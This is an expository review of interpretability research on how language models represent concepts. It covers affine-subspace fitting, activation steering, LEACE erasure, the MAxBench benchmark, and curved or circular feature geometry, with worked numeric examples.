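Sometimes data determine the readout space but not the individual rows that span it. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for a simplified model of how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Each task is to predict a number y = w · x from an input x, and the vectors w for all tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace. If the inputs have mean 0 and a known covariance matrix Λ, the average of yx within a task is Λw. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives w, and the vectors from r tasks span the subspace if they are linearly independent.

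For example, tasks with w = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0) show that the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, but not whether the underlying concepts are those two vectors, the two axes or some other pair in the plane. Tang and colleagues therefore describe the subspace as identifiable up to rotation. Rajendran and colleagues can recover individual concepts because their filters treat some concepts separately.

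The proof covers linear regression, not transformers. Tang and colleagues looked for a similar subspace in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, and corrupted versions of those prompts, for instance with the answers shuffled. Accuracy was 66.0% with the intact prompts and 40.0% with the corrupted ones. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 from the intact run into the corrupted run raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

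These 73 dimensions matter to the output, but they may not be the subspace in the theorem. The experiment used 34 relations, and under the theorem these could span at most 34 dimensions. Layer 30 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, so some of the directions may carry the answer rather than the relation the model inferred from the examples.

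## Estimating a concept's subspace and steering with it

A theorem can guarantee that a concept's equations are identifiable, but a researcher with a few thousand activations still has to choose how to fit a subspace. Different methods can give very different subspaces for the same data.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. Two sentences about dogs give (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two sentences about cats give (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The dog points satisfy x₁ − x₂ = 1, the cat points satisfy x₁ − x₂ = −1, and the mean of all four points is the origin.

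### Fitting the subspace

The table describes six methods as Appapogu and colleagues implemented them for MAxBench. Each produces a set of points Lq + c with k free directions.

| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Activations for the concept | Subtract the mean and find the directions of greatest variation | The first k directions |
| Factor analysis | Activations for the concept | Fit k shared factors plus separate noise for each entry | The k columns that multiply the factors |
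| Differences of class means | Activations labelled by class, such as "dog" | Subtract the class means from each other in pairs | The k main directions of the differences |
| Linear probe | The same | Train a classifier to tell the classes apart | The k main directions of its weights |
| Schatten probe | The same | Train the classifier with a penalty that favours low-rank weights | As many directions as the weights' effective rank |
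| Mixture of factor analysers | Activations from general text, plus examples with and without the concept | Fit thousands of factor analysers and choose the one most specific to the concept | That analyser's mean and k directions |

The first five methods use the mean activation of the concept's examples as the offset c, so they differ only in the basis L. For the four dog and cat points, PCA, the difference of class means and a probe give three different lines. The first principal direction is about (0.75, 0.66), because the two sentences about each animal differ more than the animals do. The difference of the class means is (2, 0). A probe that maximises the gap between the classes has weights along (1, −1), almost perpendicular to the first principal direction.

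With more than two classes, the singular value decomposition gives the main directions. The seven days of the week, for example, have 21 pairwise differences, but these span at most six dimensions because each is a combination of the six differences from Monday.

Factor analysis assumes that x = μ + Lz + ε, where z holds k independent factors and ε is independent noise with its own variance for each entry. The covariance of x is then LLᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. Suppose ten entries rise and fall together with variance 1 each, while another varies independently with variance 50. The first principal direction lies along the noisy entry's axis, because the shared movement has a total variance of only 10. A single factor instead describes the shared movement of the ten entries. But rotating the coordinates can change which variation factor analysis treats as noise,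 whereas PCA gives the same subspace after any rotation.

The Schatten probe penalises the sum of the pth powers of the weight matrix's singular values. With p = 1, this is the nuclear norm that Jameel and Schockaert used, and singular values of 2 and 2 have the same penalty as 4 and 0. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 2√2 ≈ 2.8 for 2 and 2 but √4 = 2 for 4 and 0, so training favours a single direction. Appapogu and colleagues tried values of p from 0.1 to 0.9.

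*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) proposed dividing a model's whole activation space into regions, each with its own mean and directions of variation. This mixture model gives the probability that an activation came from each region. Appapogu and colleagues used 9,000 regions and picked the one whose average probability was highest for the concept's examples relative to other examples. *From Directions to Regions* reports that such mixtures often steer better than sparse autoencoders and are competitive with supervised methods at locating concepts.

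In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) had already argued for using subspaces instead of single vectors, because one vector can't capture the variety within a concept in an image classifier. They wrote each activation as a combination of a few others, grouped the activations that helped to reconstruct each other, and applied PCA to each group. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) modelled a concept in a language model with a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, because the vector from a linear probe changes with the data and the training run.

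### Moving an activation

The smallest change that makes an activation x satisfy Ax = b is to replace it with

x − A⁺(Ax − b).

The bracket contains the difference between each entry of Ax and its required value in b, and the pseudo-inverse A⁺ converts these errors into a displacement of x. If the rows of A are independent, A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, so the displacement is a linear combination of those rows. Also moving x in a direction that leaves Ax unchanged would make the displacement longer without bringing Ax closer to b.

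For example, the dog at (3, 2) does not satisfy the cats' equation, x₁ − x₂ = −1. Here A = (1, −1), the error is 1 − (−1) = 2, and A⁺ is the column (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting 2 × (0.5, −0.5) from (3, 2) gives (2, 3), which satisfies the equation.

The formula can also correct one concept while keeping others unchanged. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the image Q = (5, 3, 1, 5) had the right redness, 8, but a size of 4 instead of 2. Correcting only the size gives (5, 2, 0, 5), which lowers the redness to 7. If A includes the rows for both size and redness, the formula gives about (5.67, 2.33, −0.33, 5), with size 2 and redness 8. This requires a slightly larger change to Q.

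Other common interventions use a unit vector s or a point p in the fitted subspace. The table shows each one applied to the dog at (3, 2), with s = (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means.

| Intervention | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector, with α = −2 | x + αs | (1, 2) |
| Erase a direction | x − (s · x)s | (0, 2) |
| Reflect | x − 2(s · x)s | (−3, 2) |
| Mix with p = (1, 2), with α = 0.5 | (1 − α)x + αp | (2, 2) |
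| Satisfy the cats' equation | x − A⁺(Ax − b) | (2, 3) |

Only the first intervention produces one of the two cats in the data. The nearest point on the cats' line, (2, 3), is some way from both of them. "Nearest" depends on the coordinates, and in whitened coordinates the formula becomes

x − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ax − b),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For the four points, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the result is (1, 2), exactly the cat. Whitening helps here because it takes account of how the two entries usually vary together.

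### Erasing a concept

The same formula can remove a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to the embeddings that would prevent a linear probe from learning a concept. They proved that, under any convex training loss, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean embedding.

Equal means are enough to ensure that, under a convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant one. A linear predictor's average output for dogs is its output at the dogs' mean, and because the loss is convex, its average loss over the dogs is at least the loss at that output. If cats have the same mean, their average output is the same, so a constant predictor that always gives this output does at least as well.

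With two classes, LEACE is equivalent to the whitened formula with A = δᵀΣ⁻¹, where δ is the difference of the class means and b is the average of Ax. In the example, A is proportional to (1, −1) and b is 0, so each point (x₁, x₂) moves to (x₂, x₂). The dog at (3, 2) and the cat at (1, 2) both land on (2, 2), and the other two points land on (−2, −2). Each point moves a distance of 1, and no classifier can distinguish the animals afterwards.

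Erasing the horizontal direction also makes the means equal, but it moves the points a mean squared distance of 5 instead of 1. Erasing the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the dogs' mean at (0.5, 0.5) and the cats' at (−0.5, −0.5), and a new linear classifier can still get three of the four right. This may help explain why Naowarat and colleagues could still decode gender after removing the subspace found by logistic regression.

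LEACE needs to remove at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's embeddings by removing 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label.

They then used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between embedding entries raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech. LEACE may also damage information other than part of speech, since it raised the loss of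 Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achievable from word frequencies alone.

A linear score can also help distinguish two classes whose means are equal. Suppose every cat scores 0, while three quarters of dogs score 1 and the rest score −3. Both means are 0, but with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven in eight animals correctly. The theorem still holds, because classification accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank examples.

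It also distinguishes erasing a concept over a whole dataset from erasing it within each category of a task. For example, men and women could have the same mean embedding overall but different means among nurses. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings of short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. For a classifier trained on the original embeddings, erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. Accuracy stayed between 77% and 79% throughout.

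### Switching one concept for another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual way of erasing a direction is the special case of LEACE where the activations have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. It also extended LEACE to swap two classes by reversing the covariance between the activations and the class label. In the example, this moves each point twice as far as LEACE does. The dog at (3, 2) moves to the cat's position at (1, 2), and the cat moves to the dog's. Ordinary reflection sent the same dog to (−3, 2), which is on neither animal's line.

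We often want steering to change dogs into cats but leave cats unchanged. To do this, MidSteer transforms the activations so that their covariance with the "dog" label equals the original activations' covariance with the "cat" label. Among the affine maps that achieve this, it uses the one that changes the activations least on average.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the methods on an image generator, SDXL, by steering it to replace horses with motorcycles. All the methods worked on prompts for horses. On prompts for motorcycles, the images scored 70.7 for matching "motorcycle" both without steering and with MidSteer, but only 52.9 with ordinary reflection and 53.3 with the LEACE version.

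MidSteer had mixed results on a more abstract switch, from toxicity to helpfulness. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.344 for the best LEACE setting in the main results. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, although the switch was meant to raise it.

### Steering matrices

Rajendran and colleagues made an earlier attempt to steer with the affine definition of concepts. They started from inference-time intervention, a method that makes a language model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations for true and false answers to the same questions.

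They argued that if true answers lie near the hyperplane a · Z = b_true and false ones near a · Z = b_false, then averaging their differences over varied questions should cancel out the components in other directions and leave a vector parallel to a. This works only if true and false answers don't also differ consistently in directions parallel to the hyperplanes. The dogs and cats violate this condition. They lie exactly on their lines, x₁ − x₂ = ±1, but their mean difference is (2, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, −1).

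Their modification gives more weight to training questions that resemble the current one. If e(x) is an embedding of the current sentence from a separate model, Fᵢ is the ith false answer and Dᵢ is the difference between the activations for the ith true and false answers, the steering vector is

Σᵢ (e(x) · e(Fᵢ)) Dᵢ.

This is a fixed matrix multiplied by e(x), so they call the matrix a steering matrix. They tested it on LLaMA-7B with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each method changed the model's output probabilities.

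| Method | Accuracy | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Direction found without labels (CCS) | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Inference-time intervention, probe weights | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Inference-time intervention, mean difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix beat the best earlier method by 0.7 percentage points, but it changed the model's outputs about 50% more by this measure. Its loss on ordinary text was also higher, at 2.61 compared with 2.41 for the mean difference and 2.16 without steering. The small gain could come from steering harder rather than from choosing a better direction for each question. Rajendran and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept.

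### MAxBench

Unlike truthfulness, which has two values in that experiment, "animal" covers thousands of kinds. A workshop paper, *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, proposed steering towards such concepts by sampling points from a fitted affine subspace. Sampling can produce varied outputs about the same concept, which a fixed steering vector tends not to do. In September 2026, Appapogu and colleagues developed the idea into MAxBench, which compares ten methods on four models and six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years).

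For each member of a concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in the member's name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers removed the name and recorded the activation of each model being studied at the last remaining token, using one layer per model. For every model and concept, the first token of the right answer was among the five most likely next tokens at least 66% of the time, so the activations usually contained relevant information.

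To test a subspace, they drew random coefficients q from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the same spread in every direction, and computed p = Lq + c. They chose the spread so that as many samples as possible had lengths typical of real activations. They then replaced the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αp while it answered an unrelated instruction, reducing α as the answer went on. Each test used 30 samples on each of five instructions, giving 150 answers.

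A good subspace should be exclusive, meaning that its points evoke only the concept, and complete, meaning that they cover the whole concept. Appapogu and colleagues measured exclusivity by having a language model give each answer a concept score from 0 to 2. They measured completeness with a diversity score, also from 0 to 2, which adds the normalised entropy of the animals mentioned to that of their categories, such as birds and fish. For example, if the animals are spread evenly over three of seven categories, the category part is ln 3/ln 7 ≈ 0.56 out of 1.

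The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the concept score, the diversity score and two more scores out of 2, one for fluency and one for following the instruction. A single low score reduces a harmonic mean sharply. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.14 and an ordinary average of 1.63.

The table gives the average scores over the concepts, with the models in order of size. For methods with a choice of dimension, Appapogu and colleagues used the best-scoring dimension for each concept.

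| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| *Affine subspaces* | | | | |
| Differences of class means | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| PCA | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| *Other methods* | | | | |
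| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Single trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| *Random points around the mean* | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The tenth method fits a curve through ordered values, and Appapogu and colleagues tested it only on days of the week.

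The five affine methods scored higher than either single direction on every model, though only slightly higher than the difference of means on Llama. The choice among the five made little difference, even though such methods can find very different directions. Prompting the model to talk about the concept, with three examples, scored poorly on the smallest model but highest on the other three.

On those three models, the affine methods lost mainly on exclusivity. On Llama, their concept scores were 0.88–0.95, compared with 1.98 for prompting. Their diversity scores were close to prompting's, at 1.37–1.47 compared with 1.52. Many of their samples failed to make the model mention the concept.

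The offset accounts for much of the advantage over subspaces through the origin. When Appapogu and colleagues set it to zero and kept the basis, scores fell on all four models. On the smallest model, even random points around the concept's mean, with no fitted basis, scored 1.39. These points did badly on the other models, so the basis matters too. They may have done badly partly because they were too far from the mean. With a spread of σ in each of 4,096 directions, a random point is typically 64σ from the mean, compared with 4σ in a 16-dimensional subspace.

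The sampling method also puts sets through the origin at a disadvantage. If q has mean 0 and the offset is zero, half of the samples along a single direction point away from the concept. People normally steer by adding the vector with a chosen sign, but Appapogu and colleagues found that this made the outputs much less diverse, often repeating the same few animals. The results are good evidence that an offset helps when sampling, but weaker evidence that concepts are affine subspaces.

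On the smallest model, the 150 answers steered with factor analysis mentioned animals that weren't in the dataset 72 times on average, so the subspace did more than reproduce its training examples. But when Appapogu and colleagues fitted subspaces to a list of random nouns, some real concepts scored lower than the random list on Gemma 3 27B, and on Qwen with some methods. The method may have missed the flat structure of those concepts, or they may not have one.

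### Few dimensions or few equations

A ten-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space satisfies 4,096 − 10 = 4,086 independent equations, and most of them are unrelated to animals. The animal sentences in MAxBench are all in English, describe an animal and stop just before its name, so the fitted equations also fix the language and the type of sentence. They fix thousands of other quantities that vary between animals, but too little to be among the ten directions kept.

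Definitions like Rajendran and colleagues' are most useful when a concept has only a few equations, such as the two for small dark red objects. LEACE's 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech are another example, since 17 readings contain everything a linear probe could learn about the classes from those embeddings.

The difference matters for steering. Suppose the rows of A are perpendicular unit vectors and an activation misses each required value by 1. Satisfying 20 equations moves the activation by √20 ≈ 4.5, while satisfying 4,086 moves it by about 64. The larger move overwrites almost everything the activation contained, including what the prompt was about. Mixing in only part of a sampled point reduces the damage, but Appapogu and colleagues still found that answers with higher concept scores tended to follow the instruction less well.

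A set with few equations has the opposite problem, because it is so large that most of its points may be unlike any activation the model produces. Sampling at random from the solution set of 20 equations, for example, would be useless, so we have to start from a real activation x and change only its 20 readings, using x − A⁺(Ax − b). MAxBench doesn't include this kind of edit, so it doesn't test whether a few equations are enough to steer a model towards a concept.

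## Concepts that equations do not fit

An affine subspace is flat, infinitely thin and infinitely large, and few everyday concepts seem to be any of these. Gemma's embeddings of animal words, for example, formed a thick slab. Researchers have proposed several other shapes for concepts, though most keep part of the affine description.

### Thresholds instead of equations

An object counts as red if it is red enough, and no exact degree of redness is required. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, therefore replaces the equations with inequalities, so that a concept is an intersection of half-spaces.

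The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that describes a concept by its instances and the attributes they share. If "bird" has the attributes "has feathers" and "lays eggs", its instances are all the things that have both. "Eagle" adds "can hunt" and so has fewer instances. The concepts form a lattice, which means any two have a meet (the broadest concept contained in both) and a join (the narrowest concept that contains both).

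In the embedding space, each attribute has a direction dᵢ and a threshold τᵢ. An object at x has the attribute if dᵢ · x ≥ τᵢ. In the graded version, it has the attribute to the degree

1/(1 + exp(−α(dᵢ · x − τᵢ))),

where α controls how sharp the boundary is. With α = 2, an object exactly at the threshold has the attribute to degree 0.5, and one that exceeds it by 1 has it to degree 0.88.

If the directions are the rows of a matrix D, the concept is the region where Dx ≥ τ in every row. The affine subspace Dx = τ now contains the borderline cases, which are exactly at the threshold for every attribute. Xiong shows that moving the origin to any point in this subspace makes every threshold zero. Such a point exists if the directions are linearly independent.

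Adding an attribute, like adding an equation, never makes a concept broader, but an extra attribute usually leaves the dimension unchanged. In a plane, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 leave a single point, while x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 leave a quarter of the plane, which is still two-dimensional. The number of useful inequalities can also exceed d, since a polygon in the plane can have a hundred sides.

When attributes are inequalities, we also can't count the independent ones by computing a rank. An equation is redundant if it is a linear combination of the others, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 make x₁ − x₂ = 0 redundant. Inequalities can be combined only with non-negative weights, so x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 imply x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 but not x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.

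Xiong tested the half-spaces on five parts of WordNet, each with 1,009 to 7,704 objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 60 to 184 attributes for each part and label which objects had them. Xiong found the directions with linear discriminant analysis and set each threshold halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute. The table shows how well the half-spaces predicted the attributes, and how well the attribute scores predicted which concepts include which others. The ranges cover Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

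| Domain | Attributes, F1 (%) | Random baseline | Inclusion, F1 (%) | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82–83 | 45 | 72–77 | 47–51 |
| Plants | 82–83 | 47–48 | 57–71 | 48–50 |
| Food | 78–80 | 46 | 62–76 | 33–39 |
| Events | 70–72 | 48–49 | 62–68 | 49–50 |
| Cognition | 74–75 | 49–50 | 61–70 | 49–50 |

Thresholds therefore recover many attributes, especially physical ones. However, the attribute scores measure how well one language model's embeddings agree with another's judgements, and the two models may make the same mistakes. The scores also don't show that the embeddings have a special lattice structure. Any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random, produces a lattice, and Xiong's proof doesn't use the geometry once the thresholds have produced the table.

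The results for meets are less convincing. No vegetable is both a carrot and a parsnip, but the top terms for their meet were carrot, parsnip, radish, beet and turnip. The scoring formula may partly explain this. By definition, a meet has all the attributes of both concepts, but the formula gives it the lower of the two scores for each attribute, so an attribute that only one concept has gets a low score.

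Thresholds suit everyday categories better than equations do, and they use the same measurements. The half-space "redness at least 7" is a stack of parallel hyperplanes, one for each redness value from 7 upwards. The same row measures redness, but a range replaces the single value in b.

### Concepts with edges

In the earlier four-dimensional example, dogs lay on the line (3, 1, 2, q), where q was the dog's size. This line includes dogs of size one million and minus one million. Real activations don't reach such extreme values, so Appapogu and colleagues had to limit the spread of the points they sampled.

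Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces represents concepts by convex regions instead. As *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) explains, some points in such a region are more central than others, just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Gärdenfors supported convexity with evidence about how people divide the space of colours, and argued that convex regions are relatively easy to learn.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that convex regions arise if people assign each thing to the nearest prototype. Suppose the prototypes for red, orange and yellow are at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. Orange then covers everything from 2 to 7, but red extends from 2 to minus infinity and yellow from 7 to infinity, so a concept can be convex without having a boundary on every side.

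To test whether networks have convex classes, the researchers took pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score was the share of these points that the network still put in the class. A second score used chains of neighbouring activations instead of straight lines. Classes were approximately convex in models of images, sound, text, human movement and medical scans. Classes that were more convex in a pretrained model also tended to be recognised better after further training.

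Only the earlier layers provide evidence, because a softmax classifier guarantees a perfect straight-line score at the last layer. This evidence doesn't show whether concepts are regions or affine subspaces, since both are convex.

Conceptors, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014 for controlling recurrent neural networks, are a softer kind of subspace. If R is the average of xxᵀ over a concept's examples, the conceptor is

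C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where α is a setting called the aperture. Multiplying by C scales each principal direction by λ/(λ + α⁻²), where λ is the examples' mean square along it. With α = 1 and mean squares of 9, 1 and 0.01, the weights are 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01. Moreira and colleagues' soft projection has the same form.

Subtracting the examples' mean first gives an affine version. One minus each weight then indicates how firmly the examples fix that quantity, and the total, 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.99 = 1.59, is a soft count of equations. But C also sets no boundary, because it is a linear map and multiplying an activation by 1,000 just multiplies the result by 1,000.

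A concept's equations may not need to exclude embeddings that no image has. Rajendran and colleagues' filtered datasets multiply the density of the base collection by a weight for how well each image satisfies the equations. A dog of size one million never appears in these datasets because no image has that embedding. This works for recognising concepts, but steering also requires knowing which embeddings occur.

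### Seven days in a circle

Suppose a model represents the days of the week by seven points in three dimensions:

| Day | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 2 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 2 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 2 |

The only linear equation that all seven days satisfy is x₃ = 2 (or a multiple of it), which defines a plane. This plane contains the circle but also its empty middle. The days' mean, (0, 0, 2), satisfies the equation but is 1 away from every day, while neighbouring days are only 0.87 apart. A second linear equation would reduce the plane to a line, which crosses the circle at most twice and so excludes at least five days. Excluding the middle while keeping all seven days requires a nonlinear condition such as x₁² + x₂² = 1.

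*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar features from sparse autoencoders. The days of the week lie in order around one circle, and the months of the year around another. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

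A feature with several dimensions is irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude can be treated as separate features, but the two coordinates of a point on the unit circle can't, because if x₁ is 0.62, x₂ must be 0.78 or −0.78.

Even so, Engels and colleagues consider the circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Defining a concept as a matrix with a variable valuation can accommodate them too. If A has two rows that give x₁ and x₂, Monday is the valuation (1, 0) and Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78). Each day has its own equations, and the valuations that occur lie on the circle.

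### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle were a continuous scale, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning a time of day shifted the representation towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states.

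Researchers averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day of the week, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an activation around the curve in equal steps at layer 2. The activations in later layers and the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Some of this pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes.

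Prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. In excerpts from ordinary web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations between them.

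The regions where small changes had the least effect extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations along the spokes. In the seven-point example, Monday's spoke satisfies x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 2, but describing it also requires the inequality x₁ > 0. Without the inequality, the line would continue through the centre and pass halfway between Thursday and Friday.

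If this finding holds for other models, affine subspaces fit the days better than a continuous ring does, because a separate set of equations for each day doesn't need the points in between. They would not fit a concept that varies continuously along a curve. The steering evidence is mixed. A closed curve that Appapogu and colleagues fitted through all seven days scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, where the affine methods scored at most 1.84, but 1.71 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the affine methods scored 1.75–1.81.

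### Curves that a model reads along a line

A model may also have a curved representation without using the curve. Numbers are a good test because their embeddings are often curved. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses a curved representation of character counts to decide where to break lines. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a simpler method when asked for the larger of two two-digit numbers.

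The number embeddings lay along a curve, but changing an activation along a single direction was often enough to change the model's answer. The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two, which gives

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions, and f₁ and f₂ can be non-linear. These sums lie in a plane within a 3,584-dimensional space, and a straight line in the plane separates the cases in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Later neurons compare the numbers within small ranges and combine the results.

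The researchers also copied activations from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, so the copied activations carried the position of the larger number, not its value.

For comparing numbers, each number corresponds to a hyperplane, even though the numbers may not be evenly spaced along the direction that defines the hyperplanes and the embeddings curve in other directions. Hindupur and colleagues limit this claim to comparison and note that addition may depend on the curve. The same embedding could therefore satisfy a useful linear equation for one task but need a curved description for another.

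### Tangent spaces

Any smooth curve or surface looks nearly flat close up. The flat space that touches it at a point is called its tangent space. In the plane of the seven days, the tangent at Monday is the line x₁ = 1. A point 5 degrees around the circle from Monday misses this equation by only 0.004, while Tuesday misses it by 0.38. So a linear equation can be accurate near one instance and wrong for the category as a whole.

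*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses tangents to separate the linear parts of an activation from the curved ones. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation is a sum of a few concept vectors with positive strengths. Making one concept stronger or weaker moves the activation along that concept's vector, so the vector lies in the tangent space. For a point on a circle around the origin, the position vector is instead perpendicular to the tangent.

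For example, suppose activations have the form (a, cos θ, sin θ), where a is the strength of a linear concept and θ is a day's angle. At (3, 1, 0), the activation can move along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Projecting it onto these directions gives (3, 0, 0), the linear concept, and leaves (0, 1, 0), the day.

This worked almost perfectly in a small network that learned to reconstruct a list of eight numbers and to add numbers modulo 53 using circles. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the reconstruction but reduced accuracy on addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder had the opposite effect.

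For language models, Mackey and colleagues estimated the tangent space from how small changes to the input embeddings would change an activation. They then used a tool that ranks the words an activation is likely to lead to, and checked where relevant words appeared, such as a rhyme the model might produce later. The table gives the median rank of these words, averaged over six tests; lower is better.

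| Model | Full activation | Tangent part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

Most of the readable information was therefore in the tangent part. Arithmetic was an exception in OLMo, where the remainder alone gave better results than the full activation, and in Llama, where either part alone gave worse results than the full activation. The tangent spaces are also uncertain. In OLMo, a second estimate based on neighbouring activations overlapped with the first hardly more than a random subspace would.

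These results support linear concepts, but they don't test whether concepts are affine, because a flat set that misses the origin also leaves a remainder. If the dogs' line (3, 1, 2, q) were the whole set of activations, the point (3, 1, 2, 5) would have tangent part (0, 0, 0, 5) and remainder (3, 1, 2, 0), even though a line has no curvature. Mackey and colleagues argue that the origin has a special role in these models, partly because the models rescale activations by their length. But the projection still tests whether activations can be scaled up and down, rather than whether the set is flat. On an affine subspace the remainder is A⁺b at every point, so a remainder that varied from point to point would be better evidence of curvature.

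### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions allows at most 4,096 independent linear equations. Yet models seem to store many more features than that through superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small networks. Engels and colleagues extend the idea to circles and other irreducible multidimensional features, each in its own small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

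Nobody has counted the features in a large model, but in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give some evidence that the features are more than a product of the method used to find them. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while most directions found by principal component analysis had no match. We would expect these results if the models had a fixed stock of features and larger autoencoders found more of them, but the results don't prove that every feature in the largest autoencoders is real.

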